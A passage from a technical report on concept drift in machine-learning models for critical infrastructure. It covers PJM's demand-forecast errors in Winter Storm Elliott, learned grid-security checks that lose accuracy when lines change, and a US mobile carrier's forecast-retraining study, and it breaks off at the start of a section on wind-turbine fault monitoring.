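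Demand was ordinary for a cold winter. The peak on the 23rd almost matched the 136,867 MW that PJM had forecast for a normal winter in its seasonal study, and was well below the winter record of 143,225 MW, set in February 2015. Training data that went back further would have included that winter and the severe cold of January 2014.

The three-year window involves the same trade-off as the memory settings tested in France. It limits drift, but it also removes rare cold days, so the models have to extrapolate when severe cold returns.

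PJM examined federal heating statistics and found no significant shift toward electric heating that would explain the low forecasts. Such a shift since the model was trained, as in the heat-pump example, would have been the most likely source of drift.

PJM's forecast accuracy earlier that month also suggests that a steeper heating slope did not cause the whole error of 9,000 MW. If it had, and if heating begins below 15°C and the storm brought −10°C, the error at 0°C would have been 9,000 × 15/25 = 5,400 MW, nearly 5% of demand on an average winter day. But between 1 and 23 December, PJM's error at the daily peak exceeded 3% only once.

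This argument assumes that the error grows evenly with the cold. Heat pumps with electric backup heaters could make that assumption false, because the backup may switch on only in severe cold. A recent increase in such heaters would be real drift that might not show up in mild weather. Adjustments by PJM's staff might also have masked a smaller drift.

The holiday may have caused a similar error in the forecasts. PJM's forecasts had tended to be too high around Christmas, and its staff had corrected for this more strongly in recent years. Closed offices reduce demand on a mild holiday, but in severe cold the people at home still need heat. A correction based on mild holidays would then lower the forecast too much.

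Many other grid operators also underestimated demand on both days. They served different customers, so the weather is a more likely cause of the errors than a change limited to PJM's region, although electric heating could have spread in several regions at once.

On this evidence, extrapolation explains most of the error, though drift may have contributed a little. PJM could separate the two by retraining its models on data that include 2014 and 2015, then running them with the temperatures measured during the storm. If the error largely disappeared, the cause was the short training record. If the forecasts were still far too low, customers' response to cold had probably changed.

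### How a small drift multiplies the risk

Drift matters for reserves even if it did not cause Elliott's forecast error. Suppose demand is about 130,000 MW and forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, or 2,600 MW. A reserve of 6,060 MW is 2.33 standard deviations, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than that 1% of the time. The table shows what happens if the errors become more scattered or the forecast becomes 2% too low on average.

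| Forecast errors | Average absolute error | Chance of exceeding a 6,060 MW reserve | Reserve that restores a 1% chance (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 2%, no bias | 1.6% | 1% | 6,060 |
| Standard deviation 3%, no bias | 2.4% | about 6% | 9,090 |
| Standard deviation 2%, forecast 2% too low | 2.3% | about 9% | 8,660 |

In the last row, the average error rises by less than one percentage point, but the risk becomes about nine times as high. The average error also stays below the 3% that many grid operators aim for, according to FERC and NERC. An operator who watched only the average error would consider the second case slightly worse than the third, although the third is more dangerous.

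A normal distribution understates how often storms cause large forecast errors. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,600 MW, an underestimate of 9,390 MW or more would happen about once in 18 years of daily forecasts. PJM had errors of about that size on two consecutive days, because the same cold and holiday affected both.

The calculation also assumes that the reserve only has to cover forecast errors. During Elliott, the cold raised demand and shut down power stations, so operators needed the reserve to cover both at once. An operator who estimates the two risks separately and assumes they are independent will hold too little reserve.

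### PJM's forecasts and emergencies since

PJM's average error in June 2026 was 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at the daily peak, according to *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026). If errors at the peak are normally distributed without bias, their standard deviation is about 2.6%. When demand is 130,000 MW, the reserve in the example would then fall short nearly 4% of the time.

A normal distribution with that standard deviation would also produce an error above 3% on seven or eight days in a 30-day month. PJM had eight such days, with the forecast too high on four and too low on four, so the distribution describes this ordinary month fairly well. PJM attributed all eight errors to weather that differed from the forecast, such as unexpected thunderstorms. They are not evidence that customers had changed their behaviour.

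The largest underestimate, on 10 June, was 6.0%, not far below the errors during Elliott. PJM recorded brief reserve shortages on 2, 17 and 29 June, but none on the 10th. Whether a large error becomes an emergency therefore depends heavily on how much generation is available that day.

Demand was much higher during a heat wave the next month. PJM estimates that it reached 168,158 MW on 2 July 2026, which would break a record from 2006 if confirmed. Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, reports that PJM avoided customer blackouts even though 18,100 MW of generation had failed, above the seasonal norm of 12,800 MW. Demand response supplied an estimated 6,113 MW, far more than during Elliott.

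A PJM manager said the grid operator used every available generator that day (Micek, 2026). Demand was within 1,000 MW of the level it had a one-in-ten chance of reaching under PJM's seasonal forecast. That supports the seasonal forecast but does not measure the accuracy of the day-ahead forecast.

Generators performed better during a cold spell in January 2024 than they had during Elliott. Outages peaked at 16,119 MW, about a third of the 2022 level, and PA Environment Daily (2024) attributes part of the improvement to steadier gas supplies. During a winter storm in January 2026, the price at PJM's western trading hub reached a record $890 per megawatt-hour, according to Micek. The price suggests that power was scarce or fuel was expensive, but it is not evidence that the demand forecast was wrong.

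### Learning from a few extreme days

Forecasters cannot wait for dozens of storms like Elliott, so some researchers try to use the few extreme days they have more effectively. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, adapted a conditional neural process, a neural network that receives a set of past examples along with the day it has to forecast. The standard version gives every example the same weight. Their version, AdaCNP, gives more weight to examples that resemble the day ahead. Each past day i receives a similarity score sᵢ, and its weight is

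wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The sum covers all the examples, and a smaller τ gives more of the weight to those with high scores. Suppose the examples are one severe cold day with a score of 2 and 19 ordinary days with a score of 0. Equal weighting would give the cold day 5% of the weight. AdaCNP gives it 28% if τ is 1 and 74% if τ is 0.5. The network then forecasts both the demand and its uncertainty for each of the next 24 hours.

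Hu and colleagues tested the method on eight years of PJM data and on New England data from 1985 to 1992. In their summary, they claim a 22% reduction in mean squared error compared with the strongest competing method, but their detailed results show a much smaller gain. On the PJM data, the method's normalized error was 0.95, about 4% lower than the standard conditional neural process's 0.99. The 22% roughly matches the comparison with a weaker method, which scored 1.21. On the New England data, the errors were 0.10 and 0.11.

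A 4% reduction in squared error lowers the typical error in megawatts by only about 2%. That would have reduced PJM's error on 24 December by less than 200 MW. The differences are also smaller than their reported margins of uncertainty, and the competing methods did not include an operator's own combination of models and manual adjustments.

The test also defined extreme days broadly, as those whose demand curves differed unusually from the curves of the seven days before and after. A holiday in mild weather could meet that definition, so the results may be weak evidence about severe storms. Giving more weight to similar days helps only if the record contains some. In PJM's three years of training data, even the day most similar to 24 December 2022 would have been warmer.

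FERC and NERC recommend that operators prepare several days before extreme cold for a wider range of outcomes in demand, generator failures, fuel supplies, transmission limits and problems on neighbouring grids. In its seasonal study, PJM had already considered a peak of 143,782 MW, well above demand during Elliott. But even with allowances for a gas supply failure and no wind or solar power, PJM assumed the loss of only about 29,000 MW of generation, compared with the 47,000 MW lost during the storm.

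## Learned checks of grid security when lines and generators change

Winter Storm Elliott shut down far more generation at once than operators normally plan for. They usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working after the sudden loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. N-2 means the loss of two. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) notes that many studies test only the loss of lines, because weather and other outside influences affect lines more than other equipment.

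Researchers have trained models to check grid security faster than conventional simulation does. These models can lose accuracy as soon as someone switches off a line, whereas a demand forecast drifts when customers change.

### Checking every outage by simulation

For each possible outage, an operator's software solves the power-flow equations, which determine the voltage at every bus (a junction of lines, generators and customers, roughly a substation) and the flow on every line. The main equation states that power balances at bus i:

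pᵢ = |vᵢ| Σₖ |vₖ| · (Gᵢₖ cos θᵢₖ + Bᵢₖ sin θᵢₖ)

pᵢ is generation minus demand at bus i, |v| is voltage, and θᵢₖ is the phase angle difference between buses i and k. G and B describe the electrical properties of the lines. Both are zero for two different buses with no line between them. A similar equation covers reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage.

The usual solution method, Newton-Raphson, starts with a guess for the voltages and calculates how far each bus is out of balance. It then solves a set of linear equations for a correction to the voltages and repeats these steps until the imbalance is negligible.

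Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) report in *PFΔ* that an operator may need thousands of these solutions every five minutes. Many operators therefore use a faster but less accurate linear approximation called DC power flow. Checking pairs of outages is much harder, because a grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 single outages but almost 50 million pairs.

Engineers build a learned check by solving tens of thousands of cases by simulation and training a neural network to reproduce the results. *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* (Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) cites a speed-up of about 145 times on large grids. Rivera and colleagues measured a speed-up of only about 5 times for their fastest model, and part of that came from running it on a graphics processor.

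### How a change in the network misleads the model

Suppose three identical lines carry power to a city, and each can carry 400 MW. If one fails, the other two share its power equally. A model trained with all three lines in service learns that, after a failure, each remaining line carries half of the city's supply. The table shows what happens when the number of lines changes and the model is not retrained.

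| Lines in service | Supply to the city (MW) | Flow on each remaining line after one fails (MW) | Does the grid meet the N-1 rule? | Old model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 700 | 350 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 (one under maintenance) | 700 | 700 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 900 | 450 | No | No |
| 4 (one newly built) | 900 | 300 | Yes | No |

The model misses a dangerous state when a line is under maintenance and raises a false warning when a new line has been added. Both errors come from concept drift, because generation and demand are the same as before.

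If the network map were an input, the change would appear in the data, but the model would have to extrapolate to a map that was not in its training data, as it would with an unprecedented number of heat pumps.

### Accuracy lost after one line is disconnected

Dogoulis and colleagues measured this loss on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses. They tested three sizes of PowerFlowNet, a graph neural network that passes information along the lines of the network map, and two sizes of ResNet, a more conventional neural network. They trained the models only on the intact grid, then tested them on 2,000 intact cases and 2,000 with a random line cut. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted currents.

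| Model | 14 buses, intact | 14 buses, one line cut | 118 buses, intact | 118 buses, one line cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet, large | 0.051 | 1.467 | 0.363 | 8.293 |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 0.076 | 1.582 | 0.184 | 4.184 |
| PowerFlowNet, small | 0.055 | 2.358 | 0.415 | 7.249 |
| ResNet, medium | 0.089 | 1.789 | 0.594 | 4.536 |
| ResNet, small | 0.097 | 2.121 | 0.113 | 7.897 |

The squared error became 8 to 70 times as large, so the typical error in a current became about 3 to 8 times as large. The small ResNet was the most accurate model on the intact 118-bus grid but the second worst after an outage, so initial accuracy was again a poor guide to accuracy after an outage.

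Dogoulis and colleagues found larger errors on the 118-bus grid and suggest that the problem is worse on larger grids, but the relative increase in error was greater on that grid for only two of the five models. *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) found the opposite trend in a related task and attributes it to a single outage having less relative effect on a larger grid. Even so, an average over a large grid can hide a serious error on the lines nearest the outage.

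The location of the cut also mattered. On the 118-bus grid, the large PowerFlowNet had an error of 8.491 when the cut line touched the best-connected bus and 6.503 when it touched a bus with the median number of lines. Dogoulis and colleagues conclude that losing a line at a well-connected bus does more harm because such a bus influences more of the grid, but the evidence is mixed. Compared with cuts elsewhere, a cut at the best-connected bus raised the error by 13%, while a cut at the median bus raised it by 34%. On the 14-bus grid, a cut raised the error by 26% at the best-connected bus and lowered it by 6% at the median bus.

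Adding some outages to the training data restored much of the lost accuracy. When about a tenth of the training cases had a line missing, the large PowerFlowNet's error on outages fell to 0.078, not far above its original 0.051 on the intact 14-bus grid. The comparison is approximate because the paper's text and results caption are inconsistent about whether this test also included double outages.

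### Giving the model the new network map

Using a much larger data set of 859,800 solved cases, Rivera and colleagues confirmed that training on outages helps. Models trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly after outages, while training on single outages improved results for both single and double outages. The variety of networks in the training data seemed to matter more than the number of cases. No model came close to the precision of the Newton-Raphson method.

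A trained model can lose accuracy when the grid changes, even if it is given the correct network map. In *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) gave PowerFlowNet the correct map after removing the two most heavily loaded lines from a 30-bus grid. Its average voltage error still rose from 0.006% to 1.5% of nominal voltage, because training had fitted the model's weights to a different map.

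Their remedy corrects the model's output without changing its weights. The model predicts how far each quantity lies from its average, in standard deviations. After a line is lost, engineers simulate a few hundred cases on the new network and calculate new averages and standard deviations. If the voltage at a bus used to average 1.00 times nominal with a standard deviation of 0.01, a prediction of −1 meant 0.99. If the new average is 0.97 and the new standard deviation is 0.015, the same prediction means 0.955. The full method also corrects for how the quantities vary together.

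With 400 simulated cases, the full method reduced a conventional neural network's error by a factor of 13 after the loss of one line and 28 after the loss of two. Updating the averages alone achieved most of this reduction, a factor of about 19 after the loss of two lines. On a 300-bus grid, the full method used 4,000 cases and reduced the error by a factor of only 6.

An operator needs only one simulation to check one operating state against one outage, so a correction that first requires 400 simulations would take longer than the ordinary check. The correction saves time when the operator wants to test thousands of combinations of demand and generation on the same network, for instance while a line is out for several weeks.

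Adding a line to a grid may degrade a learned model more than removing one. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) found this in all three models it tested, GENCO, LUMINA and GridSFM, which are designed to work on many grids. When the added line was long enough, LUMINA and a version of GENCO that had been adjusted to the grid became less accurate than DC power flow. Additions may be harder because researchers usually vary the training networks by removing equipment, so the models rarely encounter added lines. Grids that are expanding for data centres and renewable energy will have such additions.

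Models have even more difficulty with a grid they were not trained on. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained models on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on a 500-bus grid. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced one model's error by up to 54.6%. Randomly removing more lines and generators helped one model but could harm the other two, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not physically operate. Training on the 500-bus grid itself still worked better than any of these steps.

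### Small average errors and large errors on single lines

*PhyPro-FM* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results on outages missing from the training data. The model takes the network map as an input and is trained to predict line flows as well as voltages. It can compare the current case with past cases on the same network, and it corrects its first answer using the remaining power imbalance at each bus. The table shows results for single outages on a 3,012-bus grid, assuming that one unit of power is 100 MW, as is usual for test grids. The last column shows the error on the worst line in each case, averaged across cases.

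| Model | Average voltage error | Average line-flow error (MW) | Error on the worst line (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional neural network | 0.45% | 4 | 1,280 |
| GENCO | 0.34% | 85 | 4,140 |
| GridSFM | 0.02% | 18 | 2,270 |
| PhyPro-FM without past cases | 0.02% | 0.2 | 6 |
| PhyPro-FM | 0.02% | 0.3 | 6 |

GridSFM predicted voltages as well as PhyPro-FM did, but its worst line-flow error was about 400 times as large because some connections have almost no electrical resistance or reactance. The flow on a line is roughly the difference in phase angle between its ends divided by its reactance, so an angle error of 0.001 changes the flow by 1 MW when the reactance is 0.1 and by 1,000 MW when it is 0.0001. PhyPro-FM avoids the division on these connections by calculating the flow from the power balance at one end.

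The comparison favours PhyPro-FM because Yang and colleagues trained the other models only to predict voltages. When they trained PhyPro-FM that way too, its worst-line error rose to 48 MW, still far below the others. PhyPro-FM did about as well on this grid without past cases as with them, which is useful because an operator may have none for a network that has just changed. The test cases involved outages, so they don't show whether the model would cope equally well with a new line.

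### Missed dangers and false warnings

An average error also does not show how often a model is wrong about safety. Suppose a line with a limit of 400 MW would carry 410 MW after an outage, and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 MW. The model predicts less than 400 MW, and so misses the overload, about 2% of the time. If a change in the network raises the standard deviation to 25 MW, the model misses the overload 34% of the time.

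The operator could compensate by treating any prediction above 350 MW as dangerous. The model would then miss this overload less than 1% of the time, but it would raise a false warning in about two-thirds of cases where the line would safely carry 360 MW.

If the model only selects outages for a full simulation, a false warning wastes some computing time. If operators act on the model's answer directly, a false warning may lead them to run more expensive power stations unnecessarily. A missed danger is worse in both cases, because nobody simulates the outage or prepares for it, and the first sign may be an overloaded line that disconnects and shifts its power onto other lines.

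Some researchers directly measure how often their models miss dangers. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) reports that its method found 98% of voltages outside the permitted range, even with three elements out of service, on grids of up to 300 buses. A model that flagged every case would find 100%, so this figure is informative only alongside the number of false warnings.

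The N-1 rule also covers the loss of every element, so good average accuracy is not enough. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained a model on a small set of high-impact outages and found it accurate enough for a majority of single outages. A security check would still need to simulate the rest.

### Replacing rotating generators with inverters

The tests so far concern the flows after the grid has settled. The first seconds after a fault depend on the generators themselves. The heavy rotating parts of conventional generators store energy and release some of it when another power station fails, which slows the fall in frequency. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines are inverter-based resources, connected through power electronics, and do not provide this automatically. The initial rate at which frequency falls is

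rate = f₀ · ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the energy stored in rotation. On a 60 Hz grid with 150,000 MW-seconds of stored energy, losing 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.2 Hz per second at first. If inverter-based plants replace half of the rotating machines, the rate doubles to 0.4 Hz per second. A model trained on the old mix of generators would still predict 0.2, even if its map of the lines were perfect.

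Some inverter-based plants also add to the loss. They can react to a voltage dip within milliseconds. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) notes that some reduce their output, pause or disconnect because nobody has programmed them to support the grid. If 500 MW of solar power stops in response to the same fault, the grid loses 1,500 MW instead of 1,000 MW. Like the data centres in Virginia, these plants follow settings that a map of lines and power stations does not include. Many rooftop solar panels use inverters too, and operators have even less information about those.

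### Comparing simulations with recorded events

Engineers had found wrong equipment data in conventional simulations long before the data-centre disconnections. On 10 August 1996, after several lines and generators had failed in western North America, power swings between distant parts of the grid grew until it broke into four separate islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. When engineers entered the same sequence of failures into the standard simulation, the simulated swings died away.

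The simulation reproduced the recorded swings only after the engineers changed how it represented generator controls, a long direct-current line and customers' demand. The region's reliability council then had generator owners test their machines and correct the data.

FERC now requires similar checks for inverter-based plants. In February 2026 it approved five standards written by NERC. One requires planners to compare their simulations with the grid's actual behaviour at least every 24 months, both for steady flows and for the response to a disturbance, using measurements that grid operators must supply. Another requires owners to provide models that represent the equipment in service, including very detailed ones for many inverter-based plants.

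Owners of existing plants do not have to provide the detailed model if the manufacturer no longer supports it. Six grid operators, including PJM and ERCOT, objected that without these models planners could not accurately assess grids with many inverters. NERC replied that owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to build the models, and that planners could use generic models with settings from similar plants. FERC kept the exemption, which may cover the plants that are hardest to simulate correctly, but required owners to document the lack of manufacturer support.

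Engineers can also check learned models against recorded events. This is especially important because these models usually learn from simulations and reproduce any errors in them. Engineers therefore need to compare the learned model with the simulation, and the simulation with measurements.

A simulation can represent a disconnected line as soon as someone updates the map, but a learned model may lose much of its accuracy the day the line is disconnected. Its owner would need to test it after each significant change in lines, generators or settings, and before switching to an updated version, rather than rely on the 24-month interval. An engineer can correct one generator's settings in a simulation, but a neural network has no single number for that generator and usually needs new training cases to fix an error.

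An operator can check a learned power-flow model's predictions without waiting for an outage, which is one advantage over demand forecasts. The operator puts the predicted voltages into the power-flow equations and calculates the imbalance at each bus. A large imbalance means the prediction is bad. But the calculation uses the operator's network map, so it cannot reveal a mistake in that map.

### Use in control rooms

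It is unclear whether any grid operator relies on a learned security check in 2026. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reported that operators had put very little machine learning research into use on live grids. The more recent results above show what the models can do on public test grids, but they don't show whether any operator uses them.

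Cassiadoro and colleagues proposed running a learned model alongside the conventional simulation to estimate whether each danger the simulation reports is real. This could reduce false alarms caused by simulation errors. But after a change in the network, a real danger may look unlike anything in the learned model's training data, and the model could misclassify it as a false alarm. It would be safer to let the learned model add warnings but not cancel them, and to check both models if their results disagree increasingly often.

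## Forecasts of mobile network performance at a US carrier

Mobile phone carriers commonly use machine learning to forecast demand, according to *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2023). The study tracks how such forecasts perform over more than four years of records from a large US carrier. Three of the eight authors worked at Verizon, but the paper does not name the carrier. It also proposes a method, Local Error Approximation of Features (LEAF), that traces new errors to particular inputs and repairs the training data for those inputs.

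### Six measures from one network

The records run from 1 January 2018 to 28 March 2022 and come from 4G base stations in one city and the suburbs and countryside around it. Each station's daily record contains 224 performance measures. The carrier kept adding stations, up to 898. A smaller data set covers 412 stations that were present throughout.

The models forecast six of the measures 180 days ahead, because the carrier needs about that long to plan and install extra capacity. Two describe use (the volume of data sent to phones and the peak number of active users), and two describe the network's performance (download speed and successful connections). The other two describe call quality (the rate of dropped calls and the share of call time lost to missing sound, known as voice gaps). Voice gaps are erratic, with a standard deviation 8.5 times their mean, compared with 0.8 times for data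 volume.

To compare errors across such different quantities, the researchers divided each root mean square error by the difference between the measure's highest and lowest values. They considered a result below 0.1 very good. They tested four main types of model: CatBoost and Extra Trees, which both combine many decision trees; a nearest-neighbour model, which uses the most similar past cases; and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. For each measure, a single model covered every station.

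### Errors that rose at different times

Before the pandemic, a CatBoost model trained on data up to July 2018 and never updated had an error of 0.102 when forecasting data volume. The error rose to 0.136 in April 2020. People at home used broadband instead of the mobile network, so the model forecast too much traffic at busy stations. By October the error had fallen to 0.089, but it climbed again from March 2021 and peaked at 0.145 in January 2022. All four types of model showed this pattern, so a weakness in one type is unlikely to explain it.

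The recovery in October 2020 is hard to interpret. The model's inputs were 180 days old, so the lockdown started to appear in them only in mid-September. The error may have fallen because people resumed their old habits or because the inputs now included their lockdown habits.

Forecasts of the other measures went wrong at other times. The peak-user forecast was worst from July to November 2019, months before the pandemic, with an error as high as 0.789. The error for voice gaps had frequent, brief spikes. Liu, Bronzino and colleagues (2021) note in the study's preprint that forecasts of dropped calls became more accurate after April 2020. An engineer monitoring only the volume forecast would have missed most of these changes.

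The study attributes drift to the pandemic, software upgrades, new equipment, and changes in how the carrier defined its measures. It links the pandemic to errors on particular dates, but lists upgrades and new definitions only as general reasons. The peak-user errors of 2019 came instead from the loss of some data, a fault in the record like the faulty thermometer in the heat-pump example.

A longer training period did not improve the forecasts of data volume. The average error was 0.114 to 0.115 whether the model was trained on one week of data or on what the paper calls one year. But the records began in January 2018 and training ended that July, so the longest training set cannot have covered all four seasons. The test therefore does not show whether training on a few full years would have reduced the error.

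### Tracing errors to ranges of an input

LEAF starts with an alarm. A statistical test compares the model's recent daily errors with earlier ones and signals when their distribution has changed.

LEAF then identifies the inputs most closely connected with the errors. It shuffles the values of one input at a time and records how much worse the forecasts become, which shows how heavily the model relies on that input. Many of the 224 measures rise and fall together, so LEAF groups the correlated ones and keeps the most important member of each group. After an alarm in early 2022, the leading group contained 32 inputs, represented by past data volume. The second group reflected poor coverage, and the third reflected gaps in voice calls.

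Next, LEAF sorts the records by the chosen input, divides them into up to 1,000 ranges and calculates the error in each one. In early 2022, the errors were concentrated at stations with a past volume of 600,000 to 1.3 million Mb, where they were more than ten times as large as in training. The training data contained no examples above 1.5 million Mb, so the model was extrapolating there. The researchers could also identify the stations concerned, and most of the worst 5% of errors came from the suburbs, which they attribute to changes in people's movements after the winter break.

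Finally, LEAF rebuilds the training set. It discards old records from the ranges with large errors and replaces them with recent records, drawn most heavily from the same ranges. It keeps old records from ranges that the model still predicts well. Suppose an input has four ranges with equal numbers of records and errors of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. If LEAF samples in proportion to the error, half of the new records come from the fourth range. For the three most erratic measures, LEAF samples in proportion to the cube of the error, which would raise that share to 90%.

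In the heat-pump example, LEAF would replace the old cold days and keep the warm ones. But it needs recent examples from the range where the model's forecasts are wrong. A mobile carrier gets busy and quiet examples every day from hundreds of base stations, while a grid operator whose alarm sounds in a mild autumn has no new cold days to add.

### LEAF compared with simpler schedules

The table shows how much each approach changed CatBoost's average error on the growing network, compared with a model that was never retrained. The number of retrainings is in brackets. Every retraining used 14 days of data. LEAF can work with one, three or five groups of inputs, and the last column gives the best result for each measure.

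| Measure | Every 7 days | Every 30 days | At each alarm | LEAF, one group | LEAF, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data volume | −40% (169) | −29% (39) | −31% (24) | −32% (37) | −33% (30) |
| Peak users | −55% (169) | −45% (39) | −51% (24) | −46% (24) | −52% (26) |
| Download speed | −27% (169) | −20% (39) | −22% (30) | −23% (27) | −23% (27) |
| Successful connections | −48% (169) | −38% (39) | −44% (25) | −44% (26) | −48% (33) |
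| Dropped calls | +48% (169) | −4% (39) | −7% (7) | −1% (9) | −7% (8) |
| Voice gaps | 0% (169) | −8% (39) | −13% (15) | −2% (13) | −12% (17) |

These results support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that LEAF consistently outperforms both periodic retraining and retraining at each alarm. With one group of inputs, LEAF beat retraining at each alarm on two of the six measures. With the best setting, it beat it on five, but by at most four percentage points, and the researchers could identify that setting only after seeing the results. Weekly retraining matched or beat LEAF on four measures.

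The paper rejects weekly retraining as too costly, but it also reports that training CatBoost on 14 days of data takes about 114 seconds. At that rate, 169 weekly retrainings over more than three years would take a little over five hours of computing in total. Checking and approving 169 new models might take a carrier far longer, but the study counts only the retrainings.

LEAF's advantage is clearer on the 412 fixed stations. Retraining at each alarm raised the error for voice gaps by 45% there, while LEAF lowered it by 6%. For data volume at urban stations, LEAF and monthly retraining each reduced the error by 34%, compared with 3% for retraining at each alarm. With the LSTM, monthly retraining increased the error on five of the six measures, while LEAF reduced it on four, including a 72% reduction for dropped calls after 11 retrainings. The results include three small increases in error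 with LEAF, despite the claim in the text that it reduced the error for every model and measure.

No approach improved CatBoost's forecasts of call quality by much. Liu and colleagues report in the preprint that LEAF reduced the 95th percentile of the error, the level that only the worst 5% of errors exceed, from 0.29 to 0.19 for data volume. LEAF reduced it only from 0.24 to 0.23 for dropped calls and left it at 0.27 for voice gaps.

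### Why retraining on recent data can make forecasts worse

Weekly retraining raised CatBoost's error for dropped calls by 48%. The study's explanation is that recent data do not always resemble future data. During the lockdown, a model trained on two weeks of data up to July 2018 had an error of 0.133 for data volume, while one trained on data up to January 2019 had an error of 0.169. The older data happened to be more like the lockdown data. Ordinary retraining also replaces the whole training set, including records that are still useful.

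Bursts make this worse. If a fault causes many dropped calls for a few days, a model trained on two weeks of data that include the burst may treat it as normal. Weekly retraining includes every burst, but monthly retraining on 14 days of data leaves out about half of the days and may miss some bursts.

A bad model also does more damage the longer it stays in use. Suppose most models have an error of 0.05, but an unusual fortnight produces one with an error of 0.25. If the carrier retrains every 180 days and uses six models, the average error rises by 67%, to 0.083. With weekly retraining, the same fortnight might produce three models with the higher error out of 169, and the average would rise by only 7%.

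Something similar may explain the odd results for voice gaps. In one test, retraining every 180 days raised the error by 76%, but retraining once a year raised it by only 6%. Retraining every 90 days raised the error by 42% in that test and lowered it by 3% in another on the same growing network. The paper does not explain the difference. If a few unlucky fortnights determine the result, neither figure is a reliable guide to the best retraining schedule.

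Before deploying a retrained model, an operator should test it against the current model on data that neither was trained on.

### How far the evidence reaches

The study replayed past data from one carrier in one metropolitan area. The researchers had no independent record of when the network had changed, so they checked the alarms against obvious events such as the lockdown and the missing data. They also tuned LEAF on the same network they tested it on. They have released only a normalized part of the records, from May 2019 to May 2020, so outsiders cannot check the rise in errors in 2021 and 2022.

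The scoring also seems to favour frequent retraining. Each retrained model forecast the days right after its retraining, using inputs from 180 days earlier. But a planner ordering equipment for 1 April 2020 needed the forecast by early October 2019, so retraining in March 2020 would have come too late to improve it. The reductions in the table therefore show how quickly a model can learn to describe a changed network, but they probably overstate how much retraining would improve decisions made half a year ahead.

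The large gain for peak users needs similar caution, because some of it may come from learning to reproduce a faulty record. After data went missing, the model that was never retrained had very large errors for more than half a year, and LEAF shortened that period to about a week.

### Work on drift in mobile networks since 2025

Under a specification from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards, a loss of accuracy can now trigger retraining automatically, according to the survey *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026). The LEAF results suggest that such a trigger needs a safeguard, because retraining at each alarm sometimes increased the error.

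Results from a neighbouring field are more favourable to using alarms to decide when to retrain. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tested capacity forecasts for an industrial partner's computing systems. Models retrained only when a detector found a change were usually about as accurate as models retrained every month, and they needed fewer updates.

Noisy data make drift alarms less reliable. In the LEAF study, an alternative detector raised no alarm for dropped calls or voice gaps at the 412 fixed stations. Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *AIEurolens*, also list sensitivity to noise among the limitations of existing detectors. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a model that routinely makes small updates and makes much larger ones after an alarm. Its detector assumes that errors are normally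 distributed while the network is stable, which may be reasonable for traffic but would not be for voice gaps.

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and correct its output. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) uses a standard technique from industrial control, in which the correction depends on the latest error, the accumulated past errors and how fast the error is changing. This suits forecasts for the next few hours or days better than a 180-day forecast, where the latest known error comes from a forecast made half a year earlier.

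Checking the inputs avoids that delay but can miss the problem, as it would with the heat pumps. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers will leave. The model met its accuracy targets for only two monthly steps. In the second, it still found about the same share of the customers who left, but many more of its warnings were false, and the checks for changed or missing inputs did not explain why. One possible reason is that fewer customers were leaving. For example, if a model catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 2% of other customers, 68% of its warnings are correct when 5% of customers leave, but only 51% are correct when 2.5% leave, even though the model's 80% and 2% rates have not changed.

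### What a wrong forecast does to service

Liu and colleagues write that if the forecast is too high, the carrier may build equipment it does not need. If it is too low, the carrier does not expand a station that needs it, and users are dissatisfied. The lockdown errors they describe were mostly overestimates, so the carrier more likely wasted money in that period. An underestimate could take longer to correct, because a carrier that notices it only when a station is congested still needs about 180 days to add capacity.

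The study reports no outage or harm to customers from a drifted forecast, and it does not discuss emergency calls. A congested station could affect emergency calls, but how much would depend on the priority the network gives them and whether another station is in range. A wrong forecast of dropped calls may send engineers to the wrong stations, but it does not itself disconnect anyone.

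## Fault-warning models for wind turbines

Wind farm owners also use models to decide where to send engineers, but here the model is itself the safety monitor. It is meant to detect a failing gearbox or generator early, so if it drifts, the owner may get no warning. At sea, the failure of either part can keep a turbine out of service for more than a month.

### How a normal-behaviour model works

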